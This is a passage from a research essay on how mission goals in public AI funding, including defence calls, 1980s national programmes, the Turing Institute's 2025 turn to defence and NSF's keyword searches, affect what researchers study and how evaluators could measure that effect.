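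The interviewees disagreed sharply about whether measurement was good for research. Some regretted that funders had stopped backing ideas that didn't score well immediately, and thought this had held back neural networks until about 2011. Others said that shared tests brought people together and helped the field drop elegant methods that didn't work. On either view, the scores influenced research, but mission language had little to do with it, since researchers who want to translate enemy radio messages and researchers who want to translate hospital leaflets can be trying to raise the same score.

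Gururaja and colleagues interviewed only people with at least three publications, most of them at North American institutions. The sample leaves out anyone who gave up because no funder would support an unfashionable method, so the interviews are better evidence of how the remaining researchers adapted than of what the field lost.

### Sixteen years of defence calls

Two of the same researchers then studied defence agencies' funding solicitations. For *Basic Research, Lethal Effects*, Widder, Gururaja and Suchman (2024) started with 46,175 solicitations issued on the federal grants website between late 2007 and late 2023. They kept the 9,292 from the defence department, then dropped everything that wasn't a PDF, mostly budget forms and templates, which left 7,187 documents. They made these searchable, used a statistical model to sort passages into 40 topics, and grouped titles that differed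 by only a few characters, so they could find calls the department issues repeatedly. They used the software to choose what to read and based their findings on that reading. They describe the findings as indicative, not as a survey of the whole collection.

They followed three recurring series that the department files under basic research. The Multidisciplinary University Research Initiative (MURI) names new topics each year, mainly in science and engineering. The Vannevar Bush Faculty Fellowship supports individual academics in broad fields, and the Minerva Research Initiative funds social science.

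Military aims appear throughout the funding calls. In the 2024 call for Bush fellowships, officials invited "blue sky" research and quoted the definition of basic research, then added that the work must relate to long-term national security needs. They also hoped the fellowships would train students for the defence workforce. In another call, the Army invited research on laser-based remote sensing and noted that it could help aim artillery. In a third call, for a network of battlefield devices, the Army classed the core programme as basic research and offered a path to applied funding afterwards.

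Widder and colleagues conclude that the label gives academics "moral wiggle room" to think of their work as having nothing to do with war. Here the label hides a goal, whereas relabelling usually adds a public goal to research that had none. To show how far such distinctions stretch, the paper cites Carnegie Mellon, which gets 42% of its research funding from the defence department. An autonomous tactical vehicle named Crusher counted as non-weapons research there because the university had not mounted a weapon on it.

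Basic research is also a small part of the department's research and development spending. In 2022 basic and applied research together made up less than 10% of that spending, and basic research got about a third as much as applied, which puts it below 2.5% of the total.

### One small problem

Calls in all three series use what Widder and colleagues name the "one small problem" caveat. Officials praise an approach for its achievements, then point out that it doesn't yet work under realistic conditions and ask for research to close the gap. In 2011, for example, MURI officials wrote that game theory, the mathematics of strategic choice, describes "emotionless geniuses" and not average people with emotions. In 2021 they praised reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error, for its "dramatic success" at games such as chess and Go, but doubted that it would work on practical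 problems.

The device lets officials defend what they have already spent and ask for more, and it lets researchers keep using the methods they know. Widder and colleagues call the relationship mutual enlistment. The military recruits researchers to work on its problems, while the technologies that researchers promise shape what the military thinks it needs. This resembles Braun's finding that agencies and the scientists they fund become almost symbiotic, but Widder and colleagues draw their evidence from the wording of funding calls.

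Praising an approach and then adding a caveat is not unique to the military, though. Scientific papers in every field open by praising earlier work and then finding a gap in it. Widder and colleagues didn't compare the defence calls with NSF's, so the caveat may reflect how people ask for research more than it reflects war. The test that the approach has yet to pass is military, however.

This is clearest in the 101 DARPA documents that Widder and colleagues found by searching for "AI". They run from March 2010 to June 2023, and three concerns recur in the ones that mention the battlefield:

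- **Knowing what is happening.** In 2010 DARPA wanted a camera for unmanned ground vehicles that could report actions as well as objects, and predict the next one. A drawing shows a boy carrying a box towards a soldier, with the prediction that he will hand it over. In 2022 the agency again wanted machines that learn to interpret images and video, but now with a human analyst working alongside to teach them.
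- **Working with machines.** In 2020 DARPA advertised a fellowship for estimating people's emotions from head-mounted cameras that don't show their faces. In 2022 it sought better ways to assure that autonomous systems were trustworthy, because without trust the military would not adopt them.
- **Spreading out the fighting.** In 2019 one DARPA office sought technologies for "increased lethality in an era of eroding dominance", by dividing the work of finding and hitting a target among many crewed and uncrewed machines.

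A month after that last call, DARPA and NSF launched a joint programme on energy-efficient hardware that can keep learning from new data. An engineer could have worked on this without thinking about its military uses.

### AI as a durable frame

Widder and colleagues call a set of ideas a "durable frame" when officials apply it to many kinds of problems year after year. In the late 2000s the MURI calls relied on control theory, the mathematics of keeping a system on course. Around 2012 large datasets and the study of networks replaced it. By the early 2020s the dominant frame was AI, and officials were describing problems in other fields in terms of AI.

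The change is clearest in neuroscience. In the 2016 Bush fellowship call, officials wanted to help soldiers cope with lost sleep and too much information, and to develop brain-machine links to aid recovery from head injuries. In later years they were still concerned with information overload, but the topic was mostly about how the brain might inspire new kinds of AI, and the brain-machine links were meant to connect soldiers with AI systems. By 2024 officials were also stressing AI's importance in applied mathematics and materials science.

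Their opinion of deep learning, the use of large neural networks with many layers, changed as well.

| Year | Series | What officials wrote about AI methods |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | MURI | Named deep learning as one way to analyse networks |
| 2018 | MURI | Complained of deep learning's "crippling fragility" |
| 2020 | MURI | Expected machine learning to make systems more effective, though tiny changes could defeat it |
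| 2021 | MURI | Predicted that autonomous systems would do many cyber tasks within ten years |
| 2024 | Bush fellowship | Treated AI as important to several other sciences |

Several calls before 2020 forbade deep learning in winning proposals. The 2017 call shows that some officials were already open to it, so Widder and colleagues go too far when they infer that the military then considered it wholly unsuitable. But the tone did change after about 2020, when officials still listed the same faults but wrote as if AI's arrival were certain. In a 2020 Minerva call, they described a world racing to develop AI "regardless of whether possessing AI capabilities equates with power".

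### Who followed whom

In these series of calls, researchers mostly took up deep learning before officials backed it, which suggests that the calls did not lead the field. Neural networks had dominated image recognition since 2012, when one won its leading contest by a wide margin. Much of academic AI had already adopted deep learning while some defence officials were still calling it fragile.

Other techniques appeared in the calls after they had become prominent in research, sometimes long after. Generative adversarial networks, in which one network makes fake images and another tries to spot them, date from 2014. One call from 2024 was entirely about them, although by then diffusion, a newer method, had largely replaced them for making images.

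There was also no military breakthrough that might have changed officials' minds. In the 2020 call, they cited the success of self-driving cars on American roads, though such cars were still in limited trials. Their confidence came from outside the department, where companies were leading the field. In 2021, 46.7% of papers in natural language processing cited BERT, a language model Google had released three years earlier, according to Gururaja and colleagues. A call for proposals could not plausibly have moved so many researchers so quickly.

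The officials may still have had good reasons to change their minds. Deep learning had improved, and officials and academics may have responded to the same results. Rivalry with China also gave the US government a reason to want AI, regardless of what was popular at universities. Elsewhere in the department, DARPA was already funding deep learning research by 2009, when few people took the method seriously.

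Funders who follow existing interests in one field can still influence what researchers in neighbouring fields study. AI researchers didn't need a Bush fellowship to interest them in neural networks. But a neuroscientist who wanted to study recovery from head injuries would have found a suitable call in 2016 and, in later years, one that was largely about AI. If the calls influenced anyone's choice of subject, they most likely influenced researchers like this one, whom studies of AI researchers would miss.

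Widder and colleagues argue that officials steer basic research by indicating that they will rank proposals by military relevance, but they cannot establish whether the calls steered anyone. They read what the department asked for, not what it funded or what the winners published, and they acknowledge that a study of awards would deepen the work. They also did not count how many calls praised, criticised or excluded deep learning. Some calls ruled it out in 2018, but the people who applied that year may have been control theorists who never used it. Comparing the papers that the 2018 and 2021 MURI winners published before and after their awards would show whether the change of wording altered who won or what they studied.

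### Fundamental research with prototypes

The label of basic research remains in use. The U.S. Army's *Broad Agency Announcement for Fundamental AI Research* (2025) invites proposals to the Army's AI integration centre. The federal grants website lists it under "Basic Scientific Research", in an entry the Army updated in May 2026. But the centre's "foundational research mission" covers applied as well as basic research, and the Army says it may also pay for advanced technology development and prototypes. Those are budget categories 6.3 and 6.4, two and three steps beyond basic research.

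In this respect the Army follows the pattern Widder and colleagues found in earlier calls, but it uses a looser word, "fundamental". That word has no budget category of its own, so it can cover a theorem and a prototype in the same announcement. The Army's summary has none of the other features they describe, such as battlefield scenes or a list of AI's faults. The Army also doesn't need to argue that AI matters, since the centre exists to bring it into the service. Pyati reports that in January 2026 the department adopted a strategy to make the whole military an "AI-first" force.

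## National AI programmes and what their evaluations found

In the 1980s Japan, the United States and Britain each spent hundreds of millions of dollars on computing programmes centred on AI, many times what ARPA had spent on speech understanding. Politicians in all three countries worried about foreign rivals. These were mission-oriented programmes, which have a stated public goal, a budget and usually a deadline. Two of the three governments commissioned formal evaluations, but the evaluators mostly examined questions other than whether a public goal changes what AI researchers study.

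### Moon landings and broad challenges

The usual model for such a programme is the Apollo project. Foray, Mowery and Nelson (2012), in *Public R&D and social challenges*, compared Apollo and the Manhattan Project with the problems governments now want research to solve, such as climate change. Apollo and Manhattan each aimed at one technical capability and ended once they achieved it. The government funded all the research and was the user of the results. New energy technology, by contrast, must be adopted by many companies and households, which may fund little of the research and already own equipment that works. Foray and colleagues concluded that Apollo is the wrong model for such problems, though they think a mission-oriented programme can work if its design fits the problem.

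The economist Mariana Mazzucato has played a leading part in bringing the moon landing back into policy debates. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, cites her in arguing that a single challenge can get many agencies and companies to work together. It also distinguishes the old "moonshot" missions, which had technical goals, from current ones, which combine technical and social goals.

The type of goal affects how easily researchers can relabel old projects to fit it. NASA would have noticed if an engineer had renamed an old project as a lunar lander, because the lander had to work on the Moon. Officials like to compare AI programmes to Apollo, but the goal of making a country more competitive has no defined end point. Almost any AI project fits that goal, and no single customer can reject the results.

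### Lighthill and the promises of the 1950s

Britain evaluated its AI research before it had a national AI programme. In 1972 the Science Research Council, which funded academic science, asked the applied mathematician James Lighthill to survey the field, and in 1973 it published his report along with replies from researchers. Lighthill divided AI into practical automation, computer models of the brain, and robot building, which was meant to connect the other two. He respected the work in the first two areas but thought the third had failed. Programs that solved toy problems broke down on larger ones because the number of possibilities grew too fast. A program that chooses among ten actions at each step has 100,000 sequences to consider after five steps and 10 billion after ten.

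Lighthill wrote that discoveries in no part of the field had produced "the major impact that was then promised". The promises included predictions that Herbert Simon and Allen Newell made in the late 1950s. *Broken Promises & Empty Threats* (Garvey, 2018) recounts that they expected a computer to become world chess champion and prove an important new theorem within ten years. The mathematician Richard Bellman called such statements magnificent but "not scientific writing". The chess prediction came true in 1997, about thirty years late.

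The Lighthill report compared AI researchers' results with their promises. This is a fair way to test their forecasts, but it poorly measures whether the promises influenced their work, because it can't distinguish a group that ignored its promises from one that spent ten years trying to keep them. It also favours whoever promises least. British support for AI shrank sharply after the report, while American groups were adjusting to the Mansfield Amendment.

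### The Fifth Generation

Garvey argues that once AI researchers' promises were no longer credible, they raised money by warning of threats. The main example is Edward Feigenbaum of Stanford, a former student of Simon's, who had advised the Japanese officials planning a large computing project. In 1981 he praised the plan in an invited talk in Tokyo and called for more international collaboration. He then toured American computer science departments at his own expense, warning of the danger from Japan. In 1983 he and Pamela McCorduck published a book urging the United States to start a large project of its own.

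Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry launched the Fifth Generation project in 1982. According to *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993), it ran for ten years in its main form, cost ¥54.15 billion (about $417 million) and employed around 100 young engineers. Companies lent the engineers to a central institute, ICOT, where they built computers with many processors working in parallel and software based on logic programming, in which the programmer states facts and rules and the machine works out what follows.

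Scholars disagree about what the ministry had promised. Donahue, in *The Next Generation Computer*, describes a decade-long effort to overtake the American computer industry. Nakamura and Shibuya (1996), in *Japan's technology policy*, argue that competitiveness was never the goal and that the ministry was paying for basic research to benefit the international community. The project failed by the first account and largely succeeded by the second. Ehud Shapiro, a logic programming researcher, wrote in 1982 that the goals were to build integrated systems for the main computer applications of the 1990s and to raise Japan's prestige by refuting the charge that it only exploited other countries' knowledge. His account is probably the best guide to the goals, because he wrote it ten years before anyone knew the results.

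In June 1992 the organisers held an evaluation workshop on Japan's Fifth Generation project and invited leading researchers in its fields, including foreign collaborators. Shapiro (1992) compared the event to "psychological warfare" against the two ministry officials present. Members of what he called the "Logic Programming Mafia" stood up one after another, praised the project and asked the ministry to keep ICOT open. As far as he knew they hadn't coordinated, so he accepted that they might be right.

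The evaluators mostly judged the technology. Warren, in *Evaluation of the FGCS Project*, credited the engineers with reaching their main concrete target, a speed of more than 100 million logical inferences per second, but noted that commercial machines had already caught up with some of ICOT's special hardware. Bibel (1992), in *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project*, praised the use of logic as a single framework for designing both machines and software. Shapiro was more critical of the applications. He wrote that they showed that the approach was practical but not that it was better than others, partly because people who didn't need them had built them in an artificial setting. He proposed about 50 grants of ¥10 million a year for research groups around the world that wanted to build their own applications.

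The project very likely redirected the engineers at ICOT. Odagiri (1997), in *Research consortia as a vehicle for basic research*, found that a temporary institute with borrowed staff was a good way around Japanese researchers' limited mobility between employers. Company engineers who would otherwise have stayed in their own laboratories spent years on parallel logic machines. But the planners chose that subject through a technical decision, and a goal such as national prestige or competitiveness would have fitted many other kinds of computing just as well.

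The project also had an effect abroad that its planners probably did not intend. Treleaven, in *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project*, thought its main impact outside Japan was on how governments organised information technology research. He wrote that companies and universities in Europe had had very little contact before the project.

### Strategic Computing

DARPA began the Strategic Computing Initiative in 1983 to develop machine intelligence, and spent $1,000,417,775.68 on it over ten years, according to *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002). Robert Kahn, who ran DARPA's computing office, believed that chips, computer designs and AI software were all ready for rapid progress, and that university researchers had been short of money since the mid-1970s. He wanted to fund all three areas and see what followed. Robert Cooper, the agency's director, doubted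 that Congress would pay for that and asked for military applications with deadlines.

The mission language changed considerably between drafts while the research plan stayed much the same. In September 1982 Kahn justified the spending by competition with Japan, but in May 1983 he named the Soviet Union instead. In the earlier draft he also listed AI topics such as speech and image understanding under "generic applications", which Roland and Shiman read as Cooper's vocabulary on top of what Kahn already wanted to do. Kahn's office was used to such rewording. When university laboratories sent in their yearly budgets, his staff often suggested descriptions of the research that would win support in Washington, and sometimes rewrote the documents themselves. "The guys who ran IPTO were ourselves," Newell said of the office, which was a main funder of his university.

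Even the choice of military applications depended partly on the research. According to Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management*, Clinton Kelly, the DARPA manager who helped to outline the applications, chose projects that Kahn's research seemed likely to make possible and that would interest the armed services, with one project for each service.

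| Part of the programme | Aim in 1983 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous Land Vehicle (Army) | A vehicle that drives itself | Cancelled, though Carnegie Mellon went on developing its own self-driving vehicles |
| Pilot's Associate (Air Force) | An electronic assistant for fighter pilots | Some useful components, then cancelled |
| Battle management (Navy) | Software that helps to plan a fleet's operations | Two working planning and analysis systems |
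| Speech | 10,000 words in an office, 500 in a noisy cockpit | By late 1989, 1,000 words from any speaker with 94% accuracy, but not yet in noise |
| Parallel computers | A system with 1,000 processors by 1987 | Machines with about 65,000 processors, hard to program for most tasks |

The self-driving vehicle is the strongest evidence that the programme redirected research. It gave computer vision researchers the task of following a road and a vehicle to test on, and the group at Carnegie Mellon kept working on the problem long after DARPA cancelled the original project. But Carnegie Mellon had built mobile robots before the programme began, so some of the effect is probably due to selection rather than redirection.

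In the May 1983 draft, Kahn proposed developing gallium arsenide, a material for computer chips, because military electronics had to survive the pulse from a nuclear explosion. John Alic gives a different reason in *Computer technology*, his 2003 *Issues in Science and Technology* review of Roland and Shiman's book. The Pentagon had given another programme a near-monopoly on research into silicon chips, and most observers thought this was why DARPA turned to gallium arsenide. If they were right, DARPA did not choose the material for the military reason Kahn gave.

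Nobody held DARPA's Strategic Computing programme to its original goal of machine intelligence. Its managers tried at least eight schemes for running it, and by about 1990 they had turned to fast computers for scientific calculation. Roland and Shiman conclude that the plan bore little resemblance to daily operations and that the research went where the technology allowed. In 1993, auditors from Congress's General Accounting Office criticised DARPA for neglecting software and for buying most of its new machines from two favoured suppliers, but neither they nor Congress asked what had become of machine intelligence. DARPA commissioned Roland and Shiman's history and then withdrew its support. By Roland's account, the official responsible thought that a favourable history would look like a whitewash and that the agency's enemies would use an unfavourable one.

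Alic complained that Roland and Shiman's history gives no sense of how much DARPA and other agencies spent on similar work before and after the programme. Without that baseline, nobody can tell how much of the billion dollars paid for new research rather than work that would have gone ahead under another budget line. Alic also thought nobody could say what DARPA would have achieved if it had kept to the original plan.

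### Alvey

Britain's response to Japan was the Alvey Programme, named after John Alvey, the engineer who chaired the committee that proposed it. Lord Trefgarne told the House of Lords in April 1983 that the government had set up the committee at the request of the computer industry, which feared overseas competition (Hansard 1983). So the companies that would receive much of the money had also asked for the mission.

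Alvey was a five-year programme worth £350 million, of which industry was to contribute £150 million. In *Policy-making in information technology*, Keliher (1987) asked why a government that advocated withdrawal from the market had put money into one of Britain's fastest-growing industries. Part of the answer may be that the programme was "pre-competitive", as a minister described it (Hansard, 1988). Companies and universities would do research together, and the companies would then compete to turn it into products. The government could therefore promise competitiveness without paying for any company's product.

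The four main subjects were software engineering, large-scale chips, the interface between people and computers, and "intelligent knowledge-based systems". The last was largely AI under another name, and British researchers have often explained the new name as a way to avoid the damage Lighthill had done to the old one. The change probably affected what got funded, because ministers might not have revived something called artificial intelligence ten years after a public body had judged it a disappointment. The new name also favoured programs that store expert knowledge over other approaches to AI, so it may eventually have changed what researchers worked on.

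The National Audit Office published a value-for-money report, *The Alvey Programme for Advanced Information Technology*, in March 1988, three months before the programme was due to end and too early to see any effect on competitiveness. The trade department and the research council commissioned the official study, which Guy and others published as *Evaluation of the Alvey programme for advanced information technology* (1991). The evaluators had started work while the projects were still running, which let them talk to researchers before memories faded. Guy and Georghiou (1989) describe this approach in *Real-time evaluation and the management of mission-oriented research*.

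The official evaluators found that Alvey had met most of its technical aims and had made collaboration normal, but had not revived the industry. Brian Oakley, who had directed the programme, largely agreed. In *Look Back in Alvey*, he argues that research support alone isn't enough to build a high-technology industry, and lists better collaboration and a pool of skilled people among the programme's benefits. Two of the large companies involved soon lost their independence. GEC and the German company Siemens took over Plessey in 1989, and Fujitsu of Japan bought most of the computer maker ICL in 1990.

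These findings cover partners, skills and sales, but not whether a university group in an Alvey consortium studied anything it wouldn't have studied with an ordinary research council grant. Foray and colleagues warn that when established companies dominate a public–private consortium, it tends to work on near-term improvements to existing technology. If that happened in Alvey, the promise of competitiveness made the research more cautious.

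### Programmes still running

In 2020 NSF began funding National AI Research Institutes, university-led groups that typically receive about $20 million over five years. Each one works on AI and on a theme such as farming, weather or education, and other agencies help fund the themes that concern them. Counts of an institute's papers, students and partner organisations would look much the same whether its members had changed subject or relabelled their existing work. A team that wins an institute for farming, for example, may have been analysing pictures of crops for years. A better evaluation would compare what the winning teams went on to publish with what the losing finalists published.

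The European Commission is well placed to test whether its funding changes what researchers study or only how they describe it, because it rejects most of the proposals it receives for Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme for 2021 to 2027, and keeps records of them. For the preceding programme, it compared companies that took part with similar companies that didn't and reported that participants had grown faster, but growth doesn't show what a company's researchers were studying. The Commission's interim evaluation of Horizon Europe, published in April 2025, prominently featured a forecast that each euro of cost could bring up to six euros of benefits by 2045. That forecast comes from economic modelling that doesn't distinguish between spending that changed the research and spending that changed only its description.

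Horizon Europe also funds the five EU Missions, on cancer, climate adaptation, cities, oceans and soil. None is about AI, though AI researchers can join their projects. Larrue writes in *The design and implementation of mission-oriented innovation policies* that such policies are meant to correct a lack of direction and coordination among public bodies. In *Monitoring and evaluation of mission-oriented innovation policies*, Larrue, Tõnurist and Jonason (2024) explain that it is hard for conventional evaluation to isolate what a mission added, because a mission contains many separate measures at different levels of government, with unclear, shifting boundaries. They propose tracking how a mission's design evolves and scoring its "readiness" at each stage. This would help officials manage a mission, but a high readiness score would not show that its laboratories had changed their research.

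The Genesis Mission's goal of doubling American research productivity sounds more like Apollo's. President Trump's order of November 2025 gave the energy department, which runs the mission, 270 days to demonstrate a first working version of a shared computing platform on at least one scientific problem. The order also requires yearly reports on topics including the platform's capabilities, its users, research results and partnerships with companies. The department started with partnerships, announcing agreements in December 2025 with 24 organisations, including most of the leading AI companies.

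A year is too short for many papers to have come out of Genesis grants. Evaluators will also have to decide what counts as redirecting research. A machine-learning researcher who leaves image recognition to work on plasma has been redirected, but a fusion physicist who starts using AI on the same plasma problem has only adopted a new method. The energy department brought all 17 of its national laboratories into the mission, so none can serve as a comparison group. And since scientists everywhere are using AI more, a comparison of productivity before and after 2025 would include gains that would have come without Genesis.

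### The missing comparison group

The basic calculation for a programme's effect on research content takes four numbers:

effect = (funded after − funded before) − (unfunded after − unfunded before)

Suppose, with invented figures, that a government funds research on expert systems, programs that imitate a specialist's reasoning. At the start, expert systems account for 20% of papers both among funded researchers and among similar researchers without funding. Five years later the share is 50% in the funded group and 40% in the unfunded group. The funded group's share has risen by 30 points and the unfunded group's by 20, so the programme's effect is 10 points. An evaluator who looked only at the funded group would have reported an effect of 30 points.

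The 10-point gap between funded researchers, at 50%, and unfunded ones, at 40%, could overstate or understate the programme's effect. If the government chose people who were already moving towards expert systems and would have reached 45% without its money, the true effect is 5 points. If the announcement itself drew in unfunded researchers who would otherwise have stopped at 30%, the true effect is 20 points. Relabelling can even reverse the sign. If an expert reads the funded papers and finds that only 35% are really about expert systems, while the unfunded researchers had no reason to relabel theirs, the estimate becomes minus 5 points.

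Most evaluators of AI programmes have been unable to make this calculation. Governments usually commission them after the programme has started, when it is too late to choose a comparison group and sometimes too late to record a baseline. A national programme tends to fund most of the country's strong groups, so the remaining groups are weaker or work on other things. The funder knows who was rejected but has promised those applicants confidentiality. The people best able to judge whether a paper is really about expert systems have often worked in the programme, as many of the evaluators in Tokyo had.

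Warren wanted critics to judge the Fifth Generation against comparable efforts by comparable institutions elsewhere. That is a sensible way to judge the quality of the work, but it can't show what AI research would have looked like without the Japanese programme, because Britain and the United States launched their programmes partly in response to it. Garvey notes that American critics who called the Fifth Generation a failure never held their own programmes similarly to account. One participant at a Strategic Computing conference said that programme was already a success because "We've got the money."

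Evaluators without a comparison group often ask participants what they would have done without the funding. The answers are useful but hard to trust, since people who hope for another grant have a reason to overstate how much the last one mattered.

Some funders, such as the Swiss National Science Foundation, already draw lots when they can't separate proposals near the funding line. Winners and losers of a draw differ only by chance, so any later difference in their papers must come from the award. But a lottery includes only people who applied, and applying may itself move them towards the topic, as Mancuso and Broström's findings on losing applicants suggest. To detect this, a funder would have to record what people were planning to study before it announced the call. It could do this cheaply by asking all its current grant holders each year what problem they plan to work on next, and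 then leaving some of them out of the first round of any new programme.

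## Governments that changed the mission in 2025 and 2026

When a government changes its mission abruptly, evaluators get part of the baseline that most programmes lack. Researchers have much the same skills and equipment the day after the announcement as the day before, so slow trends in the field can't explain a sudden change in their work. The comparison is reliable only if nothing else changed at the same time. In 2025 the British government told its national AI institute to concentrate on defence, and the US government ended grants on subjects it had turned against. The British comparison is less reliable because the institute was already closing projects when the minister wrote.

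### The Alan Turing Institute before the letter

The Alan Turing Institute in London opened in 2015 as Britain's national institute for data science and added AI to its remit two years later. Its main funder is the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), part of UK Research and Innovation (UKRI). EPSRC (2024) reported that a review panel found strong evidence of high-quality research but wanted changes in how the institute was run. EPSRC then awarded it £100 million over five years, on conditions that included a narrower focus.

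Jean Innes, chief executive since July 2023, carried out the reform under the name Turing 2.0. Ninety-three staff members signed a letter of no confidence in the leadership at the end of 2024, according to the BBC's *Minister tells Turing AI institute to focus on defence*. In April 2025 the chief scientist, Mark Girolami, said the institute would take forward only 22 of its 104 projects.

Lord Vallance, the science minister, defended the cuts in the House of Lords the following month. He said that the institute had been "spread thinly across a broad area" and would now put more money into fewer subjects (Parallel Parliament, *Science and Innovation*, 2025). The four he named were health, the environment, defence and security, and fundamental AI.

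### The minister's letter

In July 2025 Peter Kyle, Britain's technology secretary, wrote to Doug Gurr, chair of the Alan Turing Institute. He wanted the institute to focus on defence, national security and "sovereign capabilities", meaning AI that Britain controls itself. Other activity "would need to be reoriented to support this renewed focus", according to Computer Weekly's *Alan Turing Institute refocuses on security following Peter Kyle intervention*. Kyle also suggested new leaders with a relevant background. He said the institute should get the money it needed for Turing 2.0, but that further investment would depend on whether it delivered his vision, and that the government might review its long-term funding in 2026.

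The institute is legally independent, so Kyle could not order it to do anything, but he didn't need to because it depended on public money. EPSRC's core grant supplied £17.8 million of its £49.0 million income in the year to March 2025, according to the Alan Turing Institute's *Annual Report 2024-25* (2025), and no university or company was likely to replace the grant.

Innes and Gurr replied on August 15 that the institute would "step up" its defence work. They promised to continue high-impact work on health and the environment where it could support the government's missions and the interests of private and philanthropic funders (Times Higher Education, *Turing to ‘step up’ defence work after government pressure*, 2025). On September 4 Innes announced that she was leaving. Kyle lost his post in a cabinet reshuffle the same month, but the government kept his policy.

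In October the institute launched a new programme that included a mission to protect power grids, water supplies and other critical infrastructure from cyber attacks. It also hired a former air commodore, Blythe Crawford, to review how the institute could help the government in defence and intelligence. UKRI then published its own review, *Review to help shape next phase of The Alan Turing Institute*, over the Easter weekend of 2026. It judged the institute's strategic alignment and value for money "not yet satisfactory" and asked for a plan by September. The panel also wanted the institute to reinstate external scientific advice, which it had evidently let lapse.

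The list of approved subjects became shorter over these eleven months, apart from a pause in the autumn.

| Date | Who set out the priorities | Subjects |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Lord Vallance | Health, environment, defence and security, fundamental AI |
| July 2025 | Peter Kyle | Defence, national security and sovereign capabilities, with other work reoriented to support them |
| November 2025 | Baroness Lloyd, answering for the government | Defence and national security, health, environment |
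| April 2026 | UKRI's review panel | One mission, with national resilience, security and defence at its core |

The Alan Turing Institute's new chief executive, George Williamson, has taken up the theme of sovereignty. In October 2026 he argued that Britain needs its own AI because others could cut off foreign systems, according to *UK can't rely on AI that could be switched off* (Stan, 2026). *Alan Turing Institute making progress on 'value for money'* (Times Higher Education, 2026) reports that an academic review on November 30 found "positive progress" on value for money. Funders can reasonably ask about value for money, but an improvement doesn't show whether an institute's scientists have changed what they study.

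### What became of the 78 projects

The dates don't support Computer Weekly's claim that Kyle's letter led the institute to close, spin out or complete 78 projects, the figure the press cited most often in the affair. Innes listed the 78 among decisions taken in the year to March 2025, months before Kyle wrote, and Girolami's April count of 22 continuing projects implies that roughly the same number would go. The institute also ran a deficit of £9.2 million that year and was drawing on its reserves, which would have been a reason to cut projects under any minister.

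The institute shut only some of the 78. It gave one total for three different outcomes, so the number of closures is uncertain, but earlier reports narrow it down. In the spring of 2025 the institute planned to shut or offload almost a quarter of 101 initiatives, or about 25, according to a press report quoted in Slashdot's *Alan Turing Institute Plans Revamp in Face of Criticism and Technological Change*. In May the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones spoke of at least 21 projects shutting down. If those counts refer to the same review, the remaining 50 or more reached their end and the institute didn't renew them. It may have closed more that summer, when it told around 50 staff that their jobs were at risk. Personnel Today lists research on online safety, housing and health inequality among the work that was closing.

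The Turing Institute's portfolio has changed much more than the subjects of British AI research as a whole, because some of the closed or spun-out research has probably continued elsewhere. A quarter of the institute's spending went on grants to partner institutions, and many of the people on its projects hold university posts. A researcher who loses a Turing project on housing can propose the same work to another funder.

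The health and environment work that survived into the new programme was mostly large and already well advanced:

- **Hearts.** Researchers build digital copies of patients' hearts to help doctors choose treatments. They have made more than 3,800 detailed ones and have tested an automated method on scans from over 55,000 people.
- **Weather and sea ice.** FastNet, a forecasting model, is a joint project with the Met Office. Aardvark does the whole job of forecasting on a desktop computer, and IceNet predicts Arctic sea ice.
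- **Decarbonisation.** This work covers shipping, supply chains and infrastructure planning.

A partnership with the drug company Roche also continued. UKRI's call for a single mission came after this list, and it is not obvious how a digital heart would serve national security, though it may qualify as "resilience". When the BBC asked whether money for the institute would count towards Britain's NATO spending target, Downing Street said the security part of the target would include "investments that raise the overall resilience of our society". Under that definition, a government could relabel a good deal of civilian research as defence spending without changing the research.

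The institute has relabelled some work too, though the evidence is slight. Its annual report lists a project with NATS, the company that runs Britain's air traffic control, on its defence and national security page. The project, which the institute had been working on since 2021, aims to have AI control a section of airspace in trials alongside human controllers. It is mainly about safe and efficient civilian flights, although the label isn't false, because airspace is critical infrastructure.

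### Focus and defence are separate arguments

The government based its case on the institute's reliance on public money, which Kyle wrote made it "imperative" to get value for citizens, according to Holyrood's *Technology secretary demands national AI institute focus on defence*. Ministers could also cite two reviews and a staff revolt as evidence that the institute was badly run.

Staff and other critics mostly accepted that something was wrong. One employee, after consulting colleagues, called a single subject "too narrow" for a national institute, because AI is valuable for its wide range of uses. Times Higher Education's *UK’s AI powerhouse hopes undermined by Turing pivot, say critics* (2025) quotes Clement-Jones as saying that defence work wasn't "inherently problematic" but that ministers were using it as "cover for broader institutional failure". He also wanted the institute to give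 dispassionate advice on AI ethics. The institute's leaders allegedly told a staff meeting that ministers had no interest in its work on digital society and policy. The institute has since kept a small function that responds to requests in that area.

The critics have the stronger argument on one point. Weak focus is a reason to do fewer things, but it isn't a reason to choose defence over, say, heart research. Kyle's separate argument for defence was that AI had become critical to national security while Britain was committing itself to much higher defence spending. That doesn't settle whether the Turing was the right place to spend the money, though the institute was already strong in defence. Its trading subsidiary, which handles the defence and security partnership, brought in £14.4 million in the year before the letter, 29% of the institute's income.

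Given that existing strength, selection best describes the Turing case. The institute kept and expanded groups that already worked on defence, such as its centre for AI in cyber defence, and let others go. Some redirection is likely within the infrastructure mission, which is building fake industrial control systems that trick malicious software into revealing what it does. Measuring it would require knowing what the mission's researchers were working on in 2024, which the institute could find in its own staff records.

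### Flagged words at NSF

On his first day in office in January 2025, President Trump ordered US agencies to end support for diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). NSF staff then searched their active grants for terms that might indicate a breach of the order. In February the Washington Post published examples of these terms, including "women", "trauma", "barrier", "polarization" and "bias".

Several of these words have ordinary scientific uses. Polarization is a property of light. In machine learning, bias can mean a constant that a neural network adds to its inputs, or a model's tendency to make the same kind of error. The computer scientist with the image-recognition project might well write that such systems have a bias towards texture over shape, without referring to race or sex.

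A Senate committee under Ted Cruz had already searched NSF's records in this way and listed more than 3,400 grants as DEI or "neo-Marxist" propaganda. ProPublica found that the list included a study of the evolution of mint plants, whose abstract used the words "diversify" and "female".

Errors like this are hard to avoid when the forbidden subject is rare. In an invented example, 300 of 10,000 grants are about the subject, and a search flags 90% of those and 15% of the rest. It flags 270 grants correctly and 1,455 wrongly, so about five in six flagged grants are not about the subject. NSF's staff did read the flagged grants before deciding what to do. But applicants could see the lists, and those whose research had never been at issue had the most to gain from changing a word.

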